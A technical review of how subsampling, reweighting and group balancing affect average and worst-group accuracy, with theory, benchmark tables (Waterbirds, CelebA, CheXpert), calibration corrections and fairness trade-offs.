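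The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds when the majority is at least 2,000 times the size of the minority. The benchmarks are far less skewed, with a ratio of about 19 to 1 in Waterbirds. For milder skew, the evidence comes from simulations. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than small ones. The harm from large models also disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise.

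Subsampling had the expected effect on real photographs too. The CelebA test set has roughly the same skewed mix as the training set.

| Method on CelebA | Training data used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting, best small network | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, large network | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Subsampling had about the same average error as the small weighted network, and its worst-group error was 10.5 points lower. That network had the lowest worst-group error of the weighted models, but larger networks trained on all the data had a lower average error, so the comparison doesn't prove that deleting data leaves average accuracy unharmed. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that a large model and all the data both improve average accuracy, but that low worst-group error seems to require giving up one of them.

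### Early stopping and regularisation keep the weights working

The effect of loss weights doesn't always wear off. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group oversampling came within half a point of subsampling because they tuned both the stopping point and the weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing without limit, so the constant $\ln \omega_i$ continues to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty because the effect of a loss weight then depends on a setting that has no obvious connection to group sizes.

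When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for ERM, 12 for group oversampling, 10.3 for group DRO and only 1.5 for group subsampling. This is the strongest evidence that the theory matters for deep networks. It also suggests that subsampling's practical advantage is mostly that it needs less careful tuning, because well-tuned oversampling did nearly as well.

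In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examine why weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the two large classes from each other by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the small classes from each other only at step 183. With class weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. Stopping at step 100 would therefore favour the weighted network, even though both eventually fit the training data.

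The theory assumes a simplified network in which each example's internal representation can change freely. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of training labels. If the large classes are $R$ times the size of the small ones, the distinction between large classes is $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong as the distinction between small ones, so the network learns it about 3.2 times as fast when $R = 10$. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the learning times roughly equal but do not change the final solution. The work is about classes of unequal size, and its results may not carry over fully to groups defined by a spurious attribute.

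A further reason could be the resemblance between early-stopped oversampling and subsampling, which Idrissi and colleagues also used to explain the results on MultiNLI. Drawing $k$ times at random from $N$ majority examples yields on average

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

different ones. They state that their best oversampled model on CelebA stopped after three epochs and had seen only 44% of the majority. The formula actually gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. Their table of settings lists a stopping point of about six epochs, by which time the model would have seen 97%. On CelebA, then, early stopping was not a hidden form of subsampling. On Waterbirds, the best oversampled model did stop after three epochs, having seen about 64% of the landbirds on land. Subsampling keeps 1.6% of them. The resemblance is weak in both cases, and the order in which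 a network learns seems a better explanation.

### More examples reach further into the tails

The memorisation argument depends on there being many noise features. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) shows that the max-margin boundary can favour the large class even with a single feature and nothing to memorise.

Put a common class to the left of zero and a rare class to the right, with the same spread and with centres equally far from zero. The boundary that treats both classes equally is at zero. The max-margin boundary is halfway between the rightmost example of the common class and the leftmost example of the rare class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, so the common class reaches further towards the rare one and pushes the boundary in that direction. The size of the shift is

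$$\frac{M_p - M_m}{2},$$

where $M_p$ and $M_m$ are the distances from each class's centre to its most extreme example on the side facing the other class, for $p$ common and $m$ rare examples.

For bell-curve (Gaussian) data, 10,000 examples reach about 3.72 standard deviations from their centre, and 100 examples reach about 2.33. The boundary therefore moves $(3.72 - 2.33)/2$, or about 0.7 standard deviations, towards the rare class. If each class centre is 3.72 standard deviations from zero, the errors are as follows.

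| Training set | Boundary | Error on common class | Error on rare class | Average error on a 100:1 test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 common, 100 rare | 0.7 towards the rare class | 0.0005% | 0.125% | 0.0017% |
| 100 common, 100 rare | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Subsampling lowers the error on the rare class by a factor of more than twelve, but it raises the average error on the skewed test mix nearly sixfold. (The boundary after subsampling is at zero only on average, since the two most extreme examples still vary by chance.)

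Subsampling brings no reliable benefit when the data have no tails. If each class is spread evenly over an interval, the most extreme of 100 examples is already close to the edge, within about 1% of the interval's width, and 10,000 examples can't go past it. The boundary shifts by about half a per cent of the width. The paper's abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but the theorems deal with Gaussian and similar distributions, which statisticians call light-tailed. The effect depends on the most extreme value continuing to grow with the sample size.

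When groups are imbalanced instead of classes, the boundary tilts rather than shifts. Suppose both classes are equally common, but each has a majority group of 10,000 and a minority group of 100. Each group is a round cloud of points, and the spurious attribute sets the distance between the two clouds of the same class. If their centres are less than about $3.72 - 2.33 = 1.39$ standard deviations apart, the large cloud surrounds the small one. No minority example can then be a support vector, so the boundary is the same as it would be without them, and it uses the spurious feature. Subsampling makes the clouds equally wide, so the minority examples again help determine the boundary.

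The guarantee for groups covers only spurious features that are weak relative to the difference in reach. The memorisation theorem covers strong ones, and with 10,000 majority examples it requires the feature's two values to be about 30 standard deviations apart. Neither result covers the range in between, though both mechanisms could operate there.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also assume that a straight boundary can separate the training data. Gaussian data becomes harder to separate this way as the sample grows, so in their theorems they move the class centres further apart as the majority gets larger, rather than adding data to a fixed problem. The assumption is more reasonable for deep networks, which can usually fit their whole training set. As a check, Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the main feature that a network had learned on Waterbirds and found that all four groups had long tails.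 Balancing also helped when they trained a linear classifier on only four summary features. They claim only that tails might contribute to the success of subsampling.

If a boundary is shifted but not tilted, a wider margin on the side of the rare class can correct it without deleting any data. Unlike a loss weight, a wider margin changes the final boundary. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses this method for a max-margin classifier on two Gaussian classes with heavy imbalance. When the classes are far apart relative to the noise, both error rates approach zero without any correction. At a moderate distance, equal margins misclassify nearly all of the rare class, but a suitable wider margin brings both error rates close to zero. When the classes are too close together, no choice of margin does better than guessing. A tilted boundary is harder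 to correct this way because its direction is wrong as well as its position.

### A small group limits every method

The remaining explanation is about why deleting data does so little harm, rather than why it helps. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) ask how well any method could do with few minority examples. They measure excess risk, a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, on a test set drawn half from the majority and half from the minority. A minimax bound describes how well the best method performs on the problem that is hardest for it.

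When the minority is a class, they prove that the minimax excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{600}\, n_{\min}^{-1/3},$$

however large the majority is. The only assumption about the data is that the density of each class changes gradually along a single feature. To classify a point correctly, a method has to know which class is more common there on the balanced mix. Unlimited majority examples would reveal the density of the majority class exactly, but half of the comparison would still be missing.

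A simple method achieves the same rate. It deletes majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the range of the feature into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and predicts the more frequent class in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant times $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, so subsampling is optimal in that sense.

The bound is more informative about how fast the error falls as minority examples are added than about how large the error is. With 1,000 minority examples the bound is 0.017 percentage points, and halving it takes eight times as many. The result also doesn't rule out a method that keeps all the data and has, say, half the error of subsampling on every problem, because a constant factor doesn't affect the rate.

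Groups within classes are a different case, because the majority may then contain useful information about the minority. Here Chatterji and colleagues assume that the same input has the same label probabilities in both groups, and that the groups differ only in which inputs are common. They define the overlap $\tau$ as one minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so it is 0 when the groups share no inputs and 1 when they are identical. The lower bound becomes

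$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\bigr)^{1/3}}.$$

Majority examples help little when the overlap is much smaller than $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is 1% with 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples. The expression in the large brackets rises from 200 at zero overlap to 5,150 at 50% overlap, which lowers the bound by a factor of about three. The guarantee for subsampling doesn't improve with overlap, so a method that uses all the data could do better when overlap is high.

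Chatterji and colleagues think a large overlap is unlikely in real datasets. In Waterbirds it must be close to zero, because no picture shows the same bird on both land and water. But a landbird has the same bill and feet on either background, and a network that recognises them can apply what it learns from the majority to the minority. The theorem does not assume any such structure, and Chatterji and colleagues say a method would have to exploit it to beat subsampling.

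An experiment on CIFAR-10 started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, used 80% of them for training, and tested on 1,000 pictures of each animal. The networks already used a weighted loss with early stopping. Adding only dogs raised test accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats changed it little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio of five to one gained less than 2 points more than adding the dogs alone. Group DRO and two other modified losses gave similar results. Extra majority pictures therefore improved accuracy on a balanced test set very little, even with methods that could use them.

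Other comparisons don't fit so neatly. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results for subsampling and for the best competing method.

| Dataset | Measure | Best method | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tenfold class imbalance | test accuracy | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, tenfold class imbalance | test accuracy | 59.5% | 53.1% |

The scores for the four standard benchmarks come from Idrissi and colleagues, who found that subsampling fell clearly behind only on MultiNLI, by 9 points. That gap and the 6-point gap on CIFAR-100 show that the discarded data can contain a good deal of useful information. They don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the hardest possible problems, but they limit how far we can rely on it in practice.

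The argument depends on the test set being balanced. If the test data had the same skewed mix as the training data, most test examples would come from the majority, and the deleted examples would be the relevant ones. The bound would then shrink as the total number of examples grew, and $n^{-1/3}$ is 4.7 times smaller for 10,100 examples than for 100. So even where subsampling is optimal for a balanced test set, deleting data can still reduce accuracy on a skewed one.

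*Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024) gives theoretical results for simpler models, such as logistic regression, as one class becomes ever rarer. In the limit, deleting common examples doesn't change the error if those left still greatly outnumber the rare ones. Cutting the common class to about the size of the rare one preserves the rate at which the error shrinks, though it may change the size of the error.

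### When weighting makes better use of the data

The case for deleting data is weakest when the model can't fit every example. A common instance is retraining only a network's last layer, which has few parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses this for two Gaussian classes and a squared loss, and finds that the best loss weighting beats subsampling and that the usual weights are too small.

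Their result depends on $\delta = d/n$, the number of features divided by the number of examples, and on $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, the shares of the rare and the common class. The usual weight on the rare class is $\pi_-/\pi_+$. The weight that makes the two error rates equal is

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

If 20% of the examples are in the rare class and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. When each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it leaves only two examples per feature. As the number of examples per feature grows, the two methods converge.

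The advantage of weighting over deletion is limited. In these formulas, the best weighting performs like subsampling on a balanced dataset $2\pi_-$ times as large as the one that deletion leaves. This factor is 1.6 in the example and stays below 2 however many common examples there are. Stromberg and colleagues dispute that deletion is the better method, but their theory supports the conclusion of Chatterji and colleagues that the size of the minority is the main constraint. The formula for the best weight also fails when $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$. The rare class then has the higher error whatever its weight, which is close to what happens in models that fit every training example.

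*Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) derives the accuracy of linear classifiers when there are many features and a comparable number of examples. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, is highest when the training classes are equal in size, and the best way to equalise them is to delete some examples of the common class and add some of the rare one. Average accuracy on a test set as skewed as the training set has a small peak when the classes are balanced, but it is highest when they are heavily imbalanced, where a classifier can do well while only guessing on the rare class.

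The best way to add rare examples is less clear. Loffredo and colleagues find that generating them with more sophisticated methods works better than repeating existing ones. Xia and Klusowski find the opposite for SMOTE, a popular technique that creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones. Their error bound for SMOTE contains an extra term of order $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples and $d$ the number of features. With 1,000 examples and 10 features, this is about 0.5, and a thousand times as many examples would only halve it. Both findings can hold if the generator is good enough, since Loffredo and colleagues also draw new examples from a probabilistic model fitted to the rare class.

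Exact balance may not be the best target either. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) studies a weighted linear regression in which the researcher chooses how much influence each of two groups has. Giving the groups the shares they will have in the test data minimises bias, while leaving them at their training shares minimises variance, the part of the error that comes from having drawn one particular sample. With a finite sample, the shares that give the lowest error lie between the two and move towards the test shares as the sample grows. When the training set is small, partial balancing can therefore give lower error than full balancing, even if the test set is balanced.

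## How much accuracy does balancing cost on skewed data, and why?

On the four standard benchmarks, balancing the groups lowers average accuracy by up to about five points when the test set is as skewed as the training set. Some of this loss would remain even with unlimited data, because the model stops using a shortcut that gives the right answer on most examples. Deleting examples adds to the loss by making learning noisier. Balancing also changes how common each class appears to be, so the model predicts the rare class too often. Keeping all the data reduces the noise, and a short formula corrects for the changed class frequencies, but the model can regain the accuracy from the shortcut only by using it again.

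### The shortcut is usually right

Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier takes two yes-or-no features as input, a spurious attribute that matches the label 95% of the time and a core feature that matches it 90% of the time. Within each class, the two features' errors are independent.

| Attribute | Core feature | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% |
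| wrong | right | 4.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% |

When the two features disagree, the attribute predicts the label correctly about twice as often as the core feature, so the best rule on this mix ignores the core feature. It scores 95% on average, with 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. In a group-balanced training set, the attribute is correct only half the time, so the best rule uses the core feature. That rule scores 90% in every group, which is five points below the first rule's average on the original mix. Oversampling and loss weighting keep all the data but lead to the same rule, so they lose the same five points.

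Which rule is better depends on how many test cases come from the minority groups. If balancing costs $L$ points on the majority and gains $G$ points on the minority, it raises average accuracy once the minority share of the test set exceeds

$$m^* = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Here $L$ is 10 and $G$ is 90, so the break-even share is 10%. If the core feature were right 97% of the time, the best rule would follow it both before and after balancing, so balancing would not reduce accuracy.

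In real images, some birds are easy to recognise and others are half hidden. Suppose instead that the core feature is a measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, and that a boundary halfway between the classes still classifies 90% of birds correctly. The best rule on the skewed mix now uses both features, so a bird on water needs less evidence to count as a waterbird than a bird on land does. This rule scores 99.2% on the majority, 55.3% on the minority and 97.0% on average. Balancing now lowers average accuracy by seven points, and the break-even share rises to 21%. This rule's average and minority scores are close to the 97.3% and 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM on Waterbirds in 2019, although the classes in Waterbirds are not equally common.

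The shortcut helps most when the core evidence is ambiguous. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) compare this to medical diagnosis in *Beyond Invariance*. A positive test means less if the disease is rare among patients of that background, and a model that can infer a patient's background from the input can use the same information. They trained models on coloured digits and on CheXpert chest X-rays, then varied the correlation between attribute and label in the test data. ERM got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained to ignore the attribute performed about the same. Models that adjusted to the test data's mix of attributes and labels did better than those that ignored the attribute, especially when the correlation was strong in either direction.

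### Deleting examples makes learning noisier

With limited data, a subsampled model also has to learn the core feature from fewer examples. The effect on accuracy depends on how many examples remain for each thing the model has to learn. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using logistic regression on simulated patients. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, and lowered it more when the condition was rarer, the training set was smaller or there were more predictors.

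In the most extreme case, 1% of 2,500 patients had the condition and the model used 24 predictors. Undersampling left about 25 patients with the condition and 25 without. Ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge because some combination of the predictors separated the two groups perfectly. With real data on ovarian tumours, undersampling left 1,036 patients for a model with only three predictors, and the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

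When data is limited, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the shortcut has no predictive value, as after group balancing. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear regression with more parameters than examples, where many solutions fit the training data perfectly and removing a feature changes which one training picks. The new solution may be worse for some groups than for others, and it may rely more on a different spurious feature. They found similar effects in neural networks trained on CelebA and on toxic comments.

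Oversampling and loss weighting discard no data, although repeated or heavily weighted minority examples can still cause overfitting. Pruning fewer examples, or balancing only when training the last layer, can also reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Balancing distorts the predicted probabilities

Class subsampling on CelebA keeps all 24,267 pictures of blond people and 24,267 of the 138,503 others, a fraction of 0.175. For a face of any given appearance, the subsample therefore contains as many blond examples as before but only 17.5% as many of the others. A model trained on it overestimates the odds of blond hair by a factor of 5.7. To correct this, multiply the predicted odds by the fraction kept:

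$$\text{true odds} = \beta \times \text{predicted odds}, \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the kept fraction of the common class. With $\beta = 0.175$, a predicted probability of 50% means a true probability of 14.9%, which is the share of blond people in the training set. The model has to predict 85% before blond hair is really more likely than not. Oversampling and loss weighting distort the odds by the same factor in theory. The correction assumes that the predicted probabilities are right for the balanced data, and neural networks often need a separate calibration step for that.

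Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the distortion in the tumour data. They trained their models on 2,695 women, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested them on 674 others. The formula implies that undersampling raises the log odds by 1.44, and they measured a rise of 1.50. In their simulations, the formula implies a rise of 4.6 when 1% of patients have the condition, and the typical rise was at least 4.5. When 10% have it, the formula implies a rise of 2.2, and the typical rise was at least 2.1.

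Inflated probabilities also lower average accuracy, because the usual cut-off of 50% now flags too many people.

| Model and cut-off | Malignant tumours detected | Benign tumours cleared | All tumours classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, cut-off 50% | 31% | 96% | about 83% |
| Original data, cut-off 19.2%, or balanced data, cut-off 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% | 73–77% |

Lowering the cut-off to the share of malignant cases had about the same effect as balancing, but left the predicted probabilities intact. Those probabilities matter if a doctor wants to choose the cut-off. If doctors used the balanced models to refer every patient with a predicted risk above 30% to a specialist, they would do more harm than by referring no one, given the relative harms of missed cancers and unnecessary referrals implied by that cut-off.

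In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with models that included decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. Undersampling lowered the AUC by 0.004 and oversampling lowered it by 0.002. Resampling also raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. Few researchers check for this problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of resampling methods, says that none of the 71 empirical studies in its collection reports how well calibrated the probabilities are.

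Van den Goorbergh and colleagues restored the average predicted risk in nearly all their simulations by refitting one constant on the original data. But a constant can't correct predictions that are too extreme, and in simulations cited by Andersen and colleagues, recalibration didn't always repair the damage. Both clinical studies conclude that resampling a rare outcome has little benefit. They compare models on the same mix of patients as in the training data and don't examine spurious attributes, so they don't show whether balancing helps when a shortcut fails.

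Correcting the probabilities is harder after group balancing. For calibrated predictions on the original mix, each group needs its own correction. Sun and colleagues give the general formula, for a model that predicts the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ together:

$$p_{\text{skewed}}(y,a \mid x) \propto p_{\text{balanced}}(y,a \mid x)\; p_{\text{skewed}}(y,a),$$

where the last factor is the share of each group in the skewed data. On CelebA, a face that the balanced model considers equally likely to be blond or not would get a probability of 24.2% if it belongs to a woman and 2.0% if it belongs to a man. To classify someone as blond, the corrected model needs a balanced probability of at least 76% for a woman but 98% for a man. The probabilities are now right for each gender, but the model is using gender again.

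A practitioner can instead correct only for the class frequencies, which gives 14.9% for both genders. This figure is too low for women and too high for men, but the correction doesn't reintroduce the shortcut.

### Most of the CelebA loss comes from class frequencies

Chaudhuri and colleagues measured how much overall accuracy balancing loses on CelebA and Waterbirds. They used balanced data only to train the last layer, as DFR does, and repeated the comparison with only four summary features from the network.

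| Dataset | Features | Average accuracy, ERM → balanced | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | all | 95% → 91% | 36% → 83% |
| CelebA | four | 95% → 90% | 40% → 83% |
| Waterbirds | all | 89% → 93% | 63% → 88% |
| Waterbirds | four | 88% → 94% | 66% → 89% |

Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 pictures in CelebA's skewed test set, so raising their accuracy by 47 points corrects about 85 errors. But average accuracy fell by four points, or about 800 pictures, so the model must have made almost 900 more errors on the other groups, whose accuracy fell by about 4.5 points on average. Balancing caused roughly ten new errors for each one it corrected among blond men. With the same changes in each group's accuracy, blond men would have to make up about 9% of the test set for balancing not to lower average accuracy.

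A simple calculation suggests what caused the four-point loss in accuracy. Suppose the evidence of hair colour in a person's appearance is normally distributed and equally strong in every group, and a perfectly balanced classifier is right 91% of the time. The best rules with and without knowledge of the frequencies in CelebA would then score as follows.

| What the rule takes into account besides appearance | Average accuracy | Blond men | Blond women | Men who are not blond | Women who are not blond |
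|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender and class frequencies | 95.2% | 46% | 82% | 99.7% | 96% |
| class frequencies only | 94.4% | 76% | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| neither | 91.0% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The first and last rows are close to the measured averages, although the measured worst-group accuracies are lower (36% and 83%). In this model, ignoring gender lowers average accuracy by only 0.8 points. The other 3.4 points are lost by treating blond hair as if it were as common as other hair. A class-wide correction would recover them but lower accuracy on blond people from 91% to 76%.

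Results on the other benchmarks fit this explanation. The next table uses figures from Li and colleagues for DFR and group DRO. Each cell gives average accuracy, measured on a test mix like the training set's, followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Share of the smallest class | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 33% | 82.1 / 68.1 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 97.3 / 72.6 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
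| CelebA | 15% | 95.6 / 47.2 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| CivilComments | 11% | 92.3 / 57.1 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

DFR doesn't reduce accuracy on MultiNLI, where the three classes are equal in size, but across the four datasets the loss grows to 5.1 points as the classes become more unequal. Four datasets are too few to establish the cause, especially since the strength of the shortcut also varies. But CivilComments has the weakest shortcut of the four, so its large loss is hard to explain by shortcut strength alone.

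Changing a model's cut-offs can look like a large loss of accuracy in other settings too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines a method that adjusts a trained model's cut-offs to equalise error rates between groups. The method lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, but by only 3.2 points when both classes counted equally within each group.

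The losses can be larger outside the four benchmarks. On CheXpert, Li and colleagues report that group DRO lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 78.9% while raising worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 74.5%. The trade can also be poor when ERM already does well. Li and colleagues swapped the label and attribute in CelebA, so that the model predicted gender and hair colour was the spurious attribute. Their own method, which balances inferred groups, raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 90.6% to 92.4%, and lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points.

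Stronger regularisation can also lower average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that it did so in large models, while improving worst-group accuracy.

### Why Waterbirds averages seem to rise

In Chaudhuri and colleagues' results, balancing raised average accuracy on Waterbirds by four points because the minority groups make up half of the test pictures, compared with 5% of the training pictures. Half is well above any of the break-even shares calculated so far.

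In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) compared the group accuracies of ERM and group oversampling on Waterbirds. The last row below weights these accuracies by each group's share of the training data.

| Group | Share in training | Share in test | ERM | Group oversampling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 39% | 99.7% | 96.8% | −2.9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 11% | 93.6% | 91.9% | −1.7 |
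| Landbirds on water | 4% | 39% | 77.8% | 89.7% | +11.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 11% | 57.3% | 85.8% | +28.5 |
| Average, test mix | | | 85.8% | 92.3% | +6.5 |
| Average, training mix | | | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.7 |

The same two models show a gain of 6.5 points or a loss of 1.7, depending only on how the average is weighted. Their averages are equal at a minority share of about 14%. LaBonte and colleagues weight their Waterbirds averages by the training proportions, as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019, but other papers report the unweighted average. Readers can usually tell which average a paper uses from the ERM score, which is around 97% with weighting and between 85% and 90% without it.

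Oversampling keeps all the data, so discarded examples can't explain the 1.7-point loss. The change in class frequencies can't fully explain it either. Making waterbirds more common in training should raise accuracy on them, but it fell slightly for waterbirds on water. Losing the background as a clue would explain that fall. This evidence is weak because Kumar trained each model only once and the fall amounts to about 11 pictures.

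### Is lower accuracy on the majority a harm?

One view is that the majority loses only accuracy that came from how the data was collected. In the example with two yes-or-no features, the original rule scored 100% on the majority without using the core feature. It relied on the attribute instead, which made it wrong on every minority case. The extra accuracy could also disappear when the model moves to another hospital or website, where the correlation may be weaker or reversed. On this view, the extra ten points were luck, and 90% is the true measure of how well the model recognises what it is supposed to recognise.

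The opposing view is that the additional errors are real, regardless of why the model was accurate before. If a correlation is stable, a patient gains nothing from a doctor who ignores it. This is a version of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. It holds that a more equal outcome is not better if the only change is that the better-off have lost something. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a real case. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences in which groups see certain ads. It did so, but it also made the ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

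Balancing usually isn't levelling down in this strict sense, because the minority gains a great deal. But the objection does apply to any part of the majority's loss that doesn't help the minority. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can often be improved for one group without harming the others. When no such improvement remains, the model is on the Pareto front, and any further gain for one group must harm another. On CelebA, group DRO scored higher than Chaudhuri and colleagues' balanced model in both average accuracy (92.9% against 91%) and worst-group accuracy (88.9% against 83%). Some of the loss from balancing was therefore probably avoidable, although the figures come from different experiments.

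It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss was avoidable, because the fairness-accuracy frontier has to be estimated from limited data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows that the resulting errors affect groups unequally. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy of 83% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

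The answer also depends on which groups matter. The benchmark counts blond men and other men separately, but debates about fairness usually concern men and women as a whole. In the CelebA calculation, balancing lowers accuracy from 98.6% to 91% for all men and from 92.7% to 91% for all women. Judged by gender alone, this is levelling down, because the gap closes only by making both sexes worse off. Yet accuracy doubles for blond men, so the trade-off is mostly among men, between the many who are not blond and the few who are. In a medical setting, this could mean more false alarms for healthy men but fewer missed diagnoses among sick ones, which may be well worth it if a missed diagnosis does far more harm.

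To guard against levelling down, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a minimum performance for each group, based on how well the group would do without any fairness requirement. This protects the majority completely, but it would rule out almost every balanced model in the tables above. Sun and colleagues instead adjust the model to the mix of groups where it is used, which they estimate from unlabelled data. They acknowledge that equal-treatment rules may forbid using the attribute in this way, but argue that such rules often exist to make models work well in very different populations, which their adjustment is meant to achieve. On a skewed population, however, the adjusted model would use the shortcut again, and accuracy on the minority would fall.

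## Where has balancing hurt on data outside the standard benchmarks?

On the four benchmarks, balancing the groups lowers average accuracy somewhat but nearly always improves accuracy on the worst group. Results on other data are more mixed. Balancing has lowered worst-group accuracy on some chest X-ray tasks, and it has made an audio classifier better on one test set and worse on another. In several of these cases, balancing also changed something besides the imbalance it was meant to correct.

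### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model meant for two hospitals should be trained on data from both. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding". For each label and each of the twelve ordered pairs of hospitals, 108 settings in all, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on images from both. They tested both networks on new images from the two hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether the label applied.

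Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). Compton and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation created by merging the datasets. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images but only 1.3% of NIH images, so knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict the disease.

A network could tell which of the four hospitals an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image. The disease models' internal features identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals the models had not been trained on, but identified the disease only 70–80% of the time. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest.

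Compton and colleagues balanced pairs of hospitals by deleting images without the disease from whichever hospital had the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this means deleting about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images.

| Effect of adding the second hospital, before balancing | Settings | Balancing did worse than not balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | 2 (4%) |
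| Worst-group accuracy rose | 61 | 26 (43%) |

One of the 43% figures is the share of all settings in which adding a second hospital did harm. The other is how often balancing did harm in settings where the second hospital had helped. Balancing was a good remedy where the shortcut had caused a problem, but elsewhere it did harm nearly half the time. Of the 47 settings with a problem, training on balanced data from both hospitals beat training on one hospital in only 33. In the other 14, leaving out the second hospital was better.

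Compton and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the deleted data. When they repeated the experiment with the training set kept the same size as the original hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings instead of 27%. They also point out that a model may still use the hospital to predict disease after the disease rates match, a problem that more data wouldn't solve. Balancing helped most when the original disease rates were very different.

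The 108 settings count each pair of hospitals twice, once with each hospital as the starting point, but the balanced and unbalanced models are the same both times. So the 28 settings in which balancing did worse are 14 comparisons out of 54. Each comparison rests on three runs, and any fall counts as harm, however small. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) appears in 4.2% of MIMIC images and 4.7% of NIH images, so balancing removes only a tenth of the MIMIC images, and a change in either direction could easily be chance.

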